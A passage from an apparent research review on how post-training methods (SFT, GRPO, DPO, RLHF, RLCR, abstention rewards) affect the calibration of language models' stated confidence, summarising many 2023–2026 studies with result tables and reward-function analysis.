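| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting model | 78.2% | 0.163 | 0.806 |
| SFT | 82.0% | 0.034 | 0.879 |
| GRPO | 80.6% | 0.135 | 0.809 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.117 | 0.785 |

SFT did best on every measure, including accuracy. GRPO and DPO both lowered the expected calibration error, and GRPO left the AUROC about the same, despite the abstract's claim that the two methods "degraded confidence reliability". Only DPO's AUROC declined, and nearly all of that decline came from the maths problems, where it fell from 0.773 to 0.629. The DPO data for those problems was unusual because the rejected answer in each pair was an empty string instead of a wrong solution.

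The clearest evidence for the theory is in the results for trivia without documents, but it doesn't show up in the averages. Xie and colleagues sorted each version's answers into ten equal groups by confidence. The table compares accuracy with average confidence in the middle groups.

| Group (1 = least confident) | Starting model | SFT | GRPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 24% right, 23% confident | 15% right, 23% confident | 17% right, 0% confident |
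| 4 | 34% right, 98% confident | 23% right, 31% confident | 30% right, 0% confident |
| 5 | 45% right, 100% confident | 44% right, 46% confident | 44% right, 1% confident |
| 6 | 59% right, 100% confident | 64% right, 64% confident | 67% right, 96% confident |
| 7 | 74% right, 100% confident | 81% right, 78% confident | 79% right, 100% confident |

After SFT, confidence rises in step with accuracy. After GRPO, it jumps from almost 0 to almost 100% somewhere between 44% and 67% accuracy. A right-or-wrong reward should produce this jump. GRPO gave a point for each correct verdict, so the best policy is to say "Yes" whenever the answer is more likely right than wrong, and "No" otherwise. The starting model had a similar jump, but too early, at around 30% accuracy. GRPO moved the jump to roughly where it should be for a yes-or-no verdict, but did not make confidence rise more gradually.

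Intermediate confidence levels help a model be more cautious when a mistake would do more harm. A model whose confidence is almost always near 0 or 100% will make nearly the same decisions whether the threshold for acting is 67%, as for a deletion that can be undone, or 98%, as for a permanent one.

Xie and colleagues showed this with a system that looks up documents only when the model's confidence is below a chosen threshold. When they raised the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9, the starting model's look-up rate rose only from 25% to 31%, while the SFT version's rose from 2% to 84%. At a threshold of 0.7, the SFT version looked up documents for 58% of questions and achieved 95% of the accuracy gain it would have had from looking up documents for every question.

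### SFT as a repair

Both experiments started with models that had already been post-trained. Xie and colleagues state that Qwen3 models finish their post-training with GRPO, and they present SFT as a way to restore calibration afterwards. Both experiments therefore test whether SFT can correct overconfidence, but not how each training step affects a model that is still calibrated. Yaldiz and colleagues argue that RLVR would make such a model overconfident too, but they leave that experiment to future work.

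The SFT in both studies also differs from the kind that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. With bare labels, the loss depends only on the model's choice between a few options, so the model can learn how often each type of choice is right. With example conversations, most of the loss comes from wording, and each prompt typically has one fluent answer with no indication of its reliability. Released checkpoints of open recipes are already overconfident at the SFT stage. Xie and colleagues also trained on labelled examples of the self-check, drawn from the model's own right and wrong answers, so on three of the seven tasks they trained the confidence measure directly.

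In their maths experiments, accuracy depended heavily on the source of the training examples. Fine-tuning the model on the original solutions from the grade-school maths dataset lowered its accuracy from 92.5% to 83.1%, while fine-tuning it on correct solutions it had written itself raised accuracy from 92.5% to 94.6%.

SFT can also calibrate stated confidence if the examples contain suitable confidence values. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) reports an ECE of 0.031 from SFT alone on a 14B Qwen3 model. From the same checkpoint, 437 steps of GRPO with a Brier term in the reward left average stated confidence between 91% and 93%, while accuracy varied between 69% and 81%. The GRPO runs were only lightly tuned, so this is weak evidence against reinforcement learning.

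What a model learns about confidence from SFT may not carry over to new tasks. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, SFT on confidence statements improved calibration and made the model less overconfident on average. But on unfamiliar tasks, the model became worse at telling its right answers from its wrong ones, with AUROC falling from 0.657 to 0.612.

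### Reward models favour high stated confidence

In RLHF, a learned reward model scores the answers, and it can be biased. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, tested for one such bias by attaching confidence scores to pairs of identical answers. One copy got a random score from 7 to 10 and the other got one from 0 to 3, along with a prompt that explained the scale. The reward models consistently gave the high-confidence copy a higher reward, even for answers that the original dataset had marked as the worse of two. Because the copies were otherwise identical, the confidence score must have caused the difference. The test used only numerical scores, so it doesn't establish the same bias for confident wording.

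To see whether this bias reaches the language model, Leng and colleagues trained versions of Llama 3 8B with PPO. They report that ordinary PPO worsens calibration compared with SFT, but for this model, ECE was lower after PPO than after SFT in nine of twelve comparisons. The prompts in that training included no requests for confidence scores, so the reward model's bias had few scores to act on. When they added such requests to a quarter of the single-turn prompts and kept the same reward model, ECE on CommonsenseQA (with direct answers) rose from 0.173 to 0.222, and AUROC fell from 0.582 to 0.511, close to chance.

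They then fine-tuned the reward model to prefer high confidence on better answers and low confidence on worse ones. With the same prompts and this corrected reward model, the ECE was 0.121. Since only the reward model had changed, this result is good evidence that its bias caused much of the overconfidence. The AUROC recovered to 0.557, still below the SFT model's 0.589.

Their other repair leaves the reward model alone and changes how PPO uses its score:

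reward = r + 2(r − r̄)(s − 0.5)

Here r is the score of the answer without its confidence statement, r̄ is a running average of such scores, and s is the stated confidence from 0 to 1. High confidence raises the reward for an above-average answer and lowers it for a below-average one. This gave an even lower ECE of 0.046 on CommonsenseQA. But the formula is linear in s, so the best policy is to state 100% whenever the expected score is above average and 0% whenever it is below. Training to that optimum would produce the same all-or-nothing confidence as a right-or-wrong reward. The Brier term that Damani and colleagues later added to RLVR avoids this, and their method checks answers against known solutions instead of using a learned judge. Such a check is possible only for some tasks, so the bias remains a concern wherever a reward model judges open-ended answers.

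### Stated confidence after RLHF and reasoning training

*Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian and colleagues, 2023) found that stated confidence after RLHF is often better calibrated than token probabilities. This study compares two kinds of confidence in the same finished model, whereas Leng and colleagues compare stated confidence before and after training. Both results can hold if RLHF distorts token probabilities more than it distorts stated confidence. The 2023 study also found that RLHF had made the token probabilities of Llama 2 70B less well calibrated.

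Training a model to reason at length seems to improve the calibration of its stated confidence. In *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025) compared six reasoning models with ordinary chat models from the same four families. The reasoning models were better on every calibration measure in 33 of 36 settings. The published tables give identical figures for two of the reasoning models, QwQ and Qwen3 in thinking mode, so that count may be slightly wrong.

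Higher accuracy doesn't explain the reasoning model's better calibration. On TriviaQA, the chat model Qwen2.5-Instruct got 72% of questions right with an ECE of 0.129, and the reasoning model R1-Distill-Qwen got 73% right with an ECE of 0.042. The chat model put more than 80% of its answers in the top two confidence bands, while the reasoning model used a wider range.

The reasoning models' developers used different data and recipes, so this is not a controlled comparison of training methods. R1-Distill-Qwen, for instance, was trained on reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1. But Yoon and colleagues did test the effect of the reasoning itself by cutting the detours from R1-Distill-Qwen's reasoning, such as alternatives it had considered and rejected, and leaving only the steps that supported its final answer. Its ECE on TriviaQA rose from 0.042 to 0.161, about as bad as with no reasoning (0.150).

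They also put three examples of this exploratory style in the chat models' prompts, with no further training. The ECE of GLM-4, a Chinese open-weight model, fell from 0.150 to 0.029. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from weighing alternatives before stating a confidence, and reasoning training may help mainly by making models do this without being shown examples. Adding "Wait" to make models reason for longer did not reliably improve calibration further.

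This fits Yaldiz and colleagues' finding that reasoning makes the answer token's probability almost useless. The model states its confidence after reasoning, so the stated confidence can reflect doubts that arose during the reasoning, even when the answer is already settled.

The doubts a model expresses are a poor guide by themselves to whether its answer is correct, though. In *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive*, Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o label the reasoning in 15,282 responses from 15 models. Depending on the benchmark, reasoning models expressed uncertainty in 25% to 85% of responses, compared with 4% to 28% for ordinary chat models. But in the text-only models, responses that expressed uncertainty were only 14 percentage points less likely to be correct.

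Hard questions could explain that gap, because they cause both doubt and errors. So the researchers also sampled eight responses to each of 250 maths problems from Qwen3-4B and compared responses to the same problem. In thinking mode, accuracy differed by only 0.6 points between responses that expressed uncertainty and those that didn't. In the non-thinking version, responses that expressed uncertainty were 9 points less accurate. Expressions of doubt thus help to identify hard questions, but in the reasoning model they don't help to identify which attempts at a question went wrong.

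In the same study, one of the behaviours most closely linked to correct answers was "confidence calibration", meaning that the model's certainty matched the strength of its reasoning. Text-only models were right 99.6% of the time when GPT-4o detected this behaviour and 20.0% when it did not. But GPT-4o was given the correct answer when judging, which may have inflated the link.

Yoon and colleagues found a similar pattern when they removed hedges such as "I think" and "maybe" from the reasoning. The ECE on TriviaQA worsened from 0.042 to 0.109, but the AUROC improved from 0.782 to 0.837. The hedges had brought average confidence closer to accuracy while making it slightly harder to tell right answers from wrong ones by their confidence. Training that simply rewards more hedging could therefore improve the ECE and still leave users unsure which answers to check.

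### Confidence before, during and after reasoning

The best training method also depends on when the researcher measures confidence. Li, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, trained copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the same mixture of maths problems in three ways. In SFT, the model learned from a larger model's correct solutions. In reinforcement learning, it received a GRPO reward for correct answers. In on-policy distillation, the model (the student) wrote its own attempts, a stronger model (the teacher) supplied a probability distribution for each next token, and training moved the student's distribution towards the teacher's. The student therefore got feedback on every token, as in SFT, but on text it wrote itself, as in reinforcement learning.

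The confidence score measures how concentrated the model's probabilities are on a few possible next tokens. Before reasoning starts, the score is used to predict whether the model will solve the problem. During reasoning, it identifies weak attempts so they can be stopped early, which saves computation. Afterwards, it is used to select the most confident 10% of attempts, which then vote on the answer.

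| Training | Before: average AUROC | During: AIME 2024 accuracy with all tokens, then 30% of them | After: average accuracy of a vote among all attempts, then the top 10% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SFT | 0.526 | 18.8%, 26.9% | 59.8%, 54.4% |
| GRPO | 0.320 | 21.6%, 22.9% | 57.4%, 62.8% |
| On-policy distillation | 0.644 | 20.8%, 26.5% | 58.5%, 53.5% |

Before the GRPO model began reasoning, its confidence predicted success worse than chance, tending to be higher on problems it went on to fail. The starting model scored 0.594. But this measure depends only on the first token of the reasoning, so it may reflect how fixed the model's opening phrase is more than its assessment of the problem. Once the GRPO model had committed to an approach, its confidence separated good attempts from bad ones better than that of the other two models. The distilled model showed the reverse pattern, with its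 confidence becoming higher on wrong attempts than on right ones late in the reasoning.

SFT's advantage during reasoning is narrow. The SFT model gained the most from early stopping on AIME, a set of hard competition problems, but the distilled model gained more on the easier MATH500 set. The study covers only maths and one model family, and it measures ranking instead of calibration. Still, it is strong evidence that reinforcement learning doesn't simply destroy the information in a model's probabilities, because the probabilities after GRPO were the most useful of the three for choosing between finished attempts.

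Distillation can also raise stated confidence when the teacher has information that the student lacks. In *The Illusion of Certainty*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) studied distillation in which the teacher is the same model given extra information, such as a worked solution. That information justifies the teacher's confidence, but the student learns to copy the confidence without having the information. On science questions, one such method raised Qwen3-8B's average stated confidence from 90% to 97%.

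Zhang and colleagues conclude that this kind of distillation traps models in severe overconfidence. However, accuracy also rose, from 31% to 49%, so the gap between confidence and accuracy shrank from 59 to 48 points. On a tool-use test, where the starting model's stated confidence was already 97%, the gap stayed at 32 points. When the researchers replaced the confidence statement in the training text with the student's own success rate over several attempts, the tool-use gap almost disappeared.

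## Controlled experiments: rewarding accurate statements of confidence

Most of the training compared so far rewarded only the answer, so claiming certainty about a wrong answer did not lower a model's reward. Damani and colleagues tested their Brier reward in a method they call reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). Several later studies extend RLCR or compare their own methods with it.

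### Training with RLCR

Under RLCR, the model writes four labelled parts: its reasoning, its answer, an analysis of where the answer could be wrong, and a confidence between 0 and 1. One reward is for including all four parts in order, which makes the confidence easy for a program to find. With the separate Brier reward, a wrong answer scores −0.81 at 90% confidence and −0.04 at 20%, while a right answer scores 0.99 at 90% and 0.36 at 20%. Training uses GRPO, with 32 attempts at each question.

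Training a model to state its confidence accurately requires questions it can't always answer. Damani and colleagues used 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, each of which depends on facts from two different paragraphs. They put eight paragraphs in each prompt, including both of the needed ones for a third of the questions, only one for another third, and neither for the rest, so the model can often see from the prompt that evidence is missing. They ran a separate experiment on 15,000 maths problems that an 8B Llama model solved at most 70% of the time.

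The researchers tested the HotpotQA models on new questions that included both paragraphs needed for the answer, and on six datasets not used in training, covering trivia, maths, common sense and graduate-level science. The comparison model went through ordinary RLVR on the same training questions. It had not learned to state its confidence, so after its answer the researchers added a sentence prompting it for a number.

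One of their starting models was OLMo-2-7B-Instruct, the finished 7B model of the OLMo 2 recipe. The table gives accuracy, ECE and AUROC.

| Version | HotpotQA | Unfamiliar tasks (average) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Starting model | 16.4%, 0.79, 0.55 | 47.8%, 0.48, 0.56 |
| After RLVR | 61.7%, 0.38, 0.51 | 50.8%, 0.48, 0.53 |
| After RLCR | 61.3%, 0.09, 0.58 | 49.3%, 0.20, 0.65 |

After RLVR, accuracy and ECE add up to about 100% in both columns, which means the model said it was nearly certain of almost every answer. RLCR removed most of that overconfidence, though accuracy was 0.4 points lower than after RLVR on HotpotQA and 1.5 points lower on the unfamiliar tasks. On HotpotQA, the RLCR model's Brier score was 0.24, about what it would get by stating 61% confidence in every answer, so it had learned roughly how often it is right but little about which of its answers are right.

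RLCR did more for Qwen2.5-7B, a pretrained model. On HotpotQA, its ECE was 0.37 after RLVR and 0.03 after RLCR, and its AUROC was 0.50 after RLVR and 0.69 after RLCR. On the unfamiliar tasks, its ECE was 0.40 before training, 0.46 after RLVR and 0.21 after RLCR. Damani and colleagues conclude that ordinary reinforcement learning (RLVR) hurts calibration, but the harm in their data is modest. RLVR left OLMo's ECE on unfamiliar tasks unchanged, and it lowered both models' ECE on HotpotQA because accuracy rose.

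The reward accounts for most of RLCR's effect. When the researchers had the RLVR version of Qwen2.5 write the same analysis of its doubts before stating its confidence, its ECE on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. When they told the RLCR version to skip the analysis, its ECE rose only from 0.03 to 0.09, and its responses were less than half as long. RLCR also slightly outperformed a second 7B model trained to predict whether the RLVR model's answers were right. That model had an ECE of 0.07 on HotpotQA and 0.24 on the unfamiliar tasks.

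Results on a single dataset can mislead. The RLVR model looked well calibrated on CommonsenseQA because its usual confidence of 85–100% happened to fit the roughly 90% accuracy that every version reaches there. The RLCR model was still inconsistent on unfamiliar tasks. When it gave conflicting answers to the same question on different attempts, its confidence in them could add up to well over 100%.

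### Which reward functions work

The Brier term is only one way to score a confidence. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, worked out which rewards are safe and tested several. They describe a reward by two functions, f(c) for a right answer with confidence c and g(c) for a wrong one. If an answer has a chance p of being right, its expected reward is:

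p × f(c) + (1 − p) × g(c)

A sound reward must encourage honesty, so this expression must be largest at c = p, which requires p f′(p) + (1 − p) g′(p) = 0 for every p. To encourage effort, the reward must also give an honest model more, on average, for an answer that is more likely to be right. Under the first condition, an honest model's expected reward changes with p at the rate f(p) − g(p), so the reward for a right answer must never be lower than the reward for a wrong one with the same confidence. Since f rises with confidence and g falls, the developer only has to compare them near zero confidence.

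The Brier reward gives a model no incentive to choose an answer it knows is wrong, but only narrowly, because right and wrong answers both earn 0 at zero confidence. If the Brier penalty is doubled, a right answer at zero confidence earns −1, while a wrong one still earns 0. The model then does better to give an answer it knows is wrong and report zero confidence whenever its best answer has less than a 50% chance of being right. With the logarithmic penalty, this happens below about 65%.

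Tan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with each reward on several datasets. One was their own version of HotpotQA with two documents missing, which makes a question harder if the model needed them. Another was DeepMath, a set of difficult maths problems. The table gives accuracy on easy, medium and hard questions.

| Reward | HotpotQA with documents missing | DeepMath |
| --- | --- | --- |
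| Correctness only | 62.7%, 42.5%, 21.0% | 53.1%, 39.4%, 41.9% |
| Brier | 63.2%, 41.8%, 20.3% | 51.1%, 38.0%, 39.8% |
| Brier, double penalty | 53.0%, 23.2%, 9.6% | 0%, 0%, 0% |
| Logarithmic | 20.2%, 6.2%, 2.0% | 0%, 0%, 0% |
| Logarithmic, scaled down | 62.7%, 42.0%, 20.9% | 53.3%, 40.6%, 42.6% |

As the theory predicts, the two unsafe rewards did proportionally more damage on harder questions. By the end of training, the model sometimes wrote only "Unknown" with zero confidence. On ordinary HotpotQA, where the model answered about two-thirds of questions correctly, the same two rewards lowered its accuracy by a point or less. A reward that looks safe on a task the model handles well can therefore fail on a harder one. The outcome also depends on the model, since Damani and colleagues saw no collapse when they trained a 7B model on similar data with the logarithmic penalty.

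The scaled-down version multiplies the logarithmic penalty by about 0.19, so it is safe for any confidence above 1/203 (about 0.5%). A developer can use a logarithmic reward by scaling it down this way and disallowing more extreme confidence values.

Sound rewards also differ in how heavily they penalise overconfidence. Tan and colleagues prove that, apart from constants, each one is equivalent to a weighted average of Kalai and colleagues' penalised grading over every threshold t, where the model answers whenever its stated confidence exceeds t. The Brier reward gives threshold t a weight of 2(1 − t), so low thresholds count more. An alternative with f(c) = c and g(c) = c + log(1 − c) weights all thresholds equally. At a threshold of 98%, the one for permanently deleting the budget spreadsheet, its weight is 25 times that of the Brier reward. If an answer has a 50% chance of being right,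 claiming 90% confidence instead of 50% lowers the expected reward by 0.40 under this alternative, and claiming 10% lowers it by 0.11. Under the Brier reward, either claim lowers it by 0.16.

In the experiments, rewards that penalize overconfidence more heavily tended to produce less confident models. But the equal-weight reward also cut accuracy on easy DeepMath questions to 33%, even though it satisfies both conditions. So meeting the conditions rules out a bad incentive but doesn't guarantee that training will go well.

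### Widening the range of confidence first

A model that rarely tries stating moderate confidence learns little even from a sound reward. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* identifies this problem in reasoning models. After training with RLCR, Qwen3-8B's average confidence was still only about 10 points lower on MinervaMath than on the easier MATH-500, although its accuracy was 39 points lower.

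The researchers' remedy, CalibSFT, is a stage of supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. They sample 50 responses to each training question from the starting model. Each response gets a target confidence halfway between the question's success rate, which reflects how hard the question is, and the response's own score, which is 100% if it is right and 0% if it is wrong. If 30% of the responses are right, the right ones get a target of 65% and the wrong ones 15%, so the average target across all 50 is still 30%.

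The model solves many questions either every time or never, so 61% of these targets are exactly 0% or 100%. The researchers draw the same number of responses for each target value so that the model is trained on the whole range. It learns to state its confidence from all of these responses, but learns reasoning and answers only from the correct ones, so that it doesn't learn to imitate its mistakes.

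They tested CalibSFT on Qwen3-8B with five reinforcement learning methods. These include RLCR and DCPO, Ma and colleagues' method, which trains answers and confidence on separate signals. They also include CoCA, in which the model states its confidence before its answer, and ReDoubt, which trains confidence only after accuracy training. All the training used maths problems, and the tests covered eight maths benchmarks and eight others, on subjects such as trivia and reading comprehension. Each cell gives the average without CalibSFT and then with it.

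| Method | ECE, maths | ECE, other tasks | AUROC, other tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RLCR | 0.145, 0.086 | 0.312, 0.182 | 0.694, 0.713 |
| ReDoubt | 0.169, 0.143 | 0.240, 0.189 | 0.699, 0.739 |
| CoCA | 0.200, 0.185 | 0.241, 0.189 | 0.668, 0.712 |
| DCPO | 0.122, 0.104 | 0.324, 0.173 | 0.681, 0.728 |
| C3RL | 0.281, 0.144 | 0.480, 0.174 | 0.622, 0.630 |

CalibSFT improved every figure, and average accuracy rose by 1.2 points on maths and 1.5 on the other tasks. Outside maths, the five methods' average error ranged from 0.24 to 0.48 without CalibSFT and from 0.17 to 0.19 with it, so the starting range of confidence mattered more on those tasks than the choice of method. An average error of 17 points or more is still large for a user who relies on the model's stated confidence.

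An SFT stage can also have side effects. Damani and colleagues added one before RLCR on maths, using 500 analyses of uncertainty written by DeepSeek-R1. It improved calibration but lowered accuracy on unfamiliar tasks from 51% to 44%. The model often found the right answer and then put an unrelated number in the answer field. Adding a line to the prompt that warned against this brought accuracy back to 50%.

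### Confidence before and after reasoning

In RLCR, the model states its confidence after answering, but an estimate before starting is also useful, for instance for deciding whether to attempt a task. Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026), in *CALIBER*, trained models to give both. They scored the early estimate against the model's success rate over repeated attempts at the question, because at that point there is no particular answer to judge. They scored the later estimate against whether the answer was right.

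The early estimate was difficult to train. All attempts at a question share the same target, so if the early estimates barely differ, their rewards barely differ either. GRPO learns from differences in reward within the group of attempts, and the larger differences in the other rewards outweighed these. The early estimates collapsed to a handful of values and never recovered. Finlay and colleagues solved this by training the early estimate alone for the first 400 of the 500 steps in a 7B model and the first 100 in a 30B model.

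On held-out maths problems, the 7B model's later estimate had an ECE of 0.028, compared with 0.092 for RLCR under the same conditions and 0.059 for the best single-estimate method. The 30B model gained little, with an ECE of 0.022 compared with 0.029 for RLCR. A simplified version of CoCA had an ECE of 0.023 at that size, but its AUROC was 0.51, which suggests that it gave nearly the same confidence to every question.

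Finlay and colleagues used that maths test to choose which checkpoints to report, so the results on unfamiliar tasks are stronger evidence. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the 30B model's ECE was 0.025, compared with 0.130 for RLCR. On SimpleQA, the 7B model's ECE was 0.296, compared with 0.546 for RLCR. But the 7B model answered only 5% of SimpleQA questions correctly, so an ECE of 0.296 means its average confidence was still about 35%.

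Matching each estimate to its own target seems to help. When the researchers swapped the two targets, ECE was higher in all six comparisons on unfamiliar tasks. On maths, the swap made the 30B model worse but the 7B model slightly better. The 30B comparison is harder to interpret because the swapped version spent 400 steps on its first stage instead of 100.

The two estimates show how much the reasoning changes the model's confidence. On unfamiliar tasks, the 7B model's confidence rose by 5.0 points on average when its answer was right and fell by 3.6 points when it was wrong. Both changes were in the right direction but small, which suggests that the model's final confidence depends mostly on the question itself.

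*RL-ARC* (2026) extends RLCR by having the model state its confidence in its reasoning as well as in its answer. All these methods still train confidence in single answers. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) notes that none of the earlier methods it reviews trains an agent to predict whether a long task will succeed.

### What the model learns about itself

A model that states its confidence more accurately may have learned to recognise its errors, or it may rely on a cue that usually accompanies correct answers. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) investigated this in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition* by training ten open-weight models to predict their accuracy on multiple-choice questions about science, medicine and arithmetic. The models made each prediction before answering, and the test questions came from categories absent from training. The researchers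 read the prediction from the model's internal activations with a linear probe, a small added component, instead of having the model write a number.

They compared the predictions with two quantities. Accuracy on a question is the probability that the model gives to the correct option. Consistency measures how far the model concentrates its probability on one option, right or wrong:

consistency = 1 − H / log M

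M is the number of options, and H is the entropy of the model's probabilities. H is 0 if one option has all the probability and log M if all options are equally likely. A model that always picks the same wrong option has a consistency of 1 and an accuracy of 0.

The correlation between the models' stated predictions and their accuracy rose from 0.04 before training to 0.73 afterward. The predictions followed accuracy more closely than consistency when the test questions closely resembled the training data, but the reverse was true when the questions were less similar. On arithmetic problems that closely resembled the training problems, Qwen3.5-9B's predictions had a correlation of 0.99 with accuracy and 0.84 with consistency. On medical questions from new specialties, the correlation was 0.81 with accuracy and 0.94 with consistency. The predictions of models trained on arithmetic also followed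 consistency when the researchers tested them on medicine or science.

Yax and colleagues suggest that a model learns its own track record on familiar topics, much as an outside observer could, and that on other topics it detects how settled its answer is. This signal is a good guide to accuracy if the model's settled answers are usually right, but it fails on errors the model makes consistently. On many medical questions where Qwen3.5-9B reliably chose a wrong option, its predicted accuracy was far too high. Models learn from text that contains falsehoods, and they may hold a false belief as firmly as a true one. Yax and colleagues conclude that a model may be unable to detect such errors itself.

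Suppose an agent has learned to treat any file with "old" in its name as junk. It will label the budget spreadsheet as junk on every attempt, so its samples will agree and its stated confidence will probably be high, and neither measure would lead it to ask the user. A confidence threshold catches mistakes the model is unsure about, but to address systematic mistakes, the developer needs outcomes from the actual task, which can be used to train the agent or check its work.

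The evidence comes from small models that answered without reasoning. Reasoning might expose some consistent errors, for example when the agent opens the spreadsheet and finds this month's figures in it. But if the agent makes the same mistake each time it reasons, its answers will still agree with each other.

### Words that match the model's internal confidence

A model that can't detect its consistent errors can still report accurately how consistent its answers are. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, call this faithful uncertainty. Confident wording should mean that the model would probably give the same answer again, and hedged wording should mean that it might give a conflicting one. In principle, this doesn't require information about whether the answer is correct, because the wording depends only on the model's own state.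 Confident errors remain, which Yona and colleagues call "honest mistakes" that only better knowledge can fix.

They prefer hedging to not answering because current confidence signals are too weak to remove most errors without also withholding many correct answers. In their simulation, where the confidence signal had an AUROC of 0.71, cutting the error rate from 25% to 5% meant withholding 52% of the correct answers. Even with an AUROC of 0.85, it meant withholding about 28%.

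Researchers usually measure faithfulness by estimating a model's internal confidence from agreement between its samples and comparing it with how decisive the wording sounds to people. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) describes the usual score as 0.5 if the two are unrelated and 1 if they match perfectly. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) extends the measurement from finished answers to long reasoning.

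In *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B and several Qwen3 models for faithfulness on 2,000 factual questions. The model attaches a confidence score to each sentence and is rewarded mainly for scores that match how much its sampled responses agree. Smaller parts of the reward cover correctness, calibration to the facts and format.

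The "metacognitive feedback" is an additional step in which the model predicts what share of its scores are faithful. If a response is more faithful than the group's average, training multiplies the faithfulness part of its learning signal by 1 + Z, where:

Z = 1 − (predicted share − actual share)²

An accurate self-assessment can therefore double this part of the signal. A separate language model then converts the scores into hedges that suit the context.

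Across ten tasks, Qwen3-8B's average faithfulness score rose from 0.54 to 0.83 after reinforcement learning with metacognitive feedback, but was 0.51 after the same training without the feedback. Llama's score rose from 0.60 to 0.84 with the feedback and to 0.77 without it. GPT-5 scored 0.61 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.70, even with prompts designed to improve faithfulness. Turning the confidence numbers into words barely changed the results, but a separate model did this, so the experiment doesn't show that the trained models learned to hedge in their own prose.

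Faithfulness and calibration to the facts conflict when a model's internal confidence is wrong. Suppose a model repeats the same answer in 90% of attempts at some type of question, but that answer is right only 60% of the time. Stating 90% would be faithful to the model's internal confidence, while stating 60% would be calibrated to the facts. Under RLCR's reward, stating 90% scores 0.3² = 0.09 points lower per question on average than stating 60%, whereas a reward for faithfulness would penalise stating 60%.

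Liu and colleagues regard the trade-off between faithfulness and calibration to the facts as inherent, and say the choice between them depends on the application. Their Llama results may show this trade-off, since metacognitive feedback improved faithfulness but worsened the Brier score of the model's internal confidence from 0.20 to 0.26. Both measures improved for Qwen3-8B. An agent that deletes files without asking needs calibration to the facts, because its threshold for deletion applies to the probability that a file is actually junk. Faithful wording is more useful to someone who can check the answer, because it shows where the model was uncertain.

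## Controlled experiments: rewarding "I don't know" and requests for missing information

A model can learn to decline to answer or to ask for missing information, instead of reporting its confidence in every answer. Ordinary RLVR discourages this because right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing.

### The hallucination tax

In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) trained four models on about 40,000 competition maths problems, rewarding correct answers. Two were pretrained models (Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B) and two were finished assistants (Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct). Every prompt told the model to reply "I don't know" if it didn't know the answer. On a set of unanswerable word problems, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined 30% of the time before training and 8% after. The other three declined at most 1% of the time after training.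 Shi and colleagues call this drop in declining the "hallucination tax". It is modest in absolute terms because all four models rarely declined before training.

To build training data for a remedy, the researchers had OpenAI's o3-mini make solvable problems unsolvable. It could delete a key fact, make a key fact vague, add an impossible condition, refer to something the problem never mentions, or remove the question. In one original problem, someone writes consecutive whole numbers starting from 1 on a blackboard and erases one, and the remaining numbers average 35 7/17. The edited version omits the starting number, so the erased number could have many values. A model trained only on solvable problems assumed there were 18 numbers and answered 37. Two of the researchers checked a sample of the edits and judged 87% of them sound, so some of the training data probably rewarded declining to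 answer for the wrong reason.

When 10% of the training problems were unsolvable and answering "I don't know" to each earned a point, the three larger models declined 79% to 85% of the unanswerable word problems. The 1.5B model declined only 4%, and needed a 30% share of unsolvable problems to learn to decline. Accuracy fell by up to five percentage points on grade-school maths and by three to ten on a small set of competition problems. When half the training problems were unsolvable, Qwen2.5-7B declined about 95% of unanswerable problems, but its average accuracy on solvable ones was about 45%, compared with 55% without any unsolvable problems in training.

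The reward explains much of this downside. On a solvable problem, "I don't know" and a wrong answer both score 0. Let u be the chance that a problem is unsolvable, and p the chance of answering correctly if it is solvable. The expected reward is u for declining and (1 − u)p for answering, so declining gives a higher expected reward whenever u/(1 − u) is above p. A model that couldn't tell solvable problems from unsolvable ones would decline when p was below 11% under the 10% mix, and practically always under the 50% mix.

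### Three-valued rewards

The training above rewards declining only when the question has no answer. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) also rewarded the model for declining when it didn't know the answer. A right answer scores 1, a wrong one scores −1, and "I don't know" scores r, which the developer chooses. An answer with probability p of being right scores 2p − 1 on average, so the model should answer only when p is above (1 + r)/2. For example, a model that is 60% sure should answer if r is 0, where the threshold is 50%, and decline if r is 0.3, where the threshold is 65%.

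Two small models were trained on four-option medical exam questions. Each table cell gives the shares of right answers, wrong answers and "I don't know" responses.

| r | Threshold | Granite 2B | Qwen3 4B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −0.5 | 25% | 49%, 51%, 0% | 61%, 39%, 0% |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46%, 46%, 7% | 60%, 33%, 7% |
| 0 | 50% | 15%, 6%, 78% | 56%, 27%, 16% |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0%, 0%, 100% | 48%, 10%, 41% |

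At r = −0.5, the threshold equals the chance of guessing correctly among four options, and neither model declined to answer any question. As r rose, the smaller model went almost directly from answering everything to answering nothing, while the larger model's correct answers fell more gradually. Jha and colleagues attribute this to better internal calibration in the larger model. A simpler explanation is that Granite was right about 47% of the time before training and Qwen about 67%, so a threshold of 50% is above Granite's average accuracy and below Qwen's.

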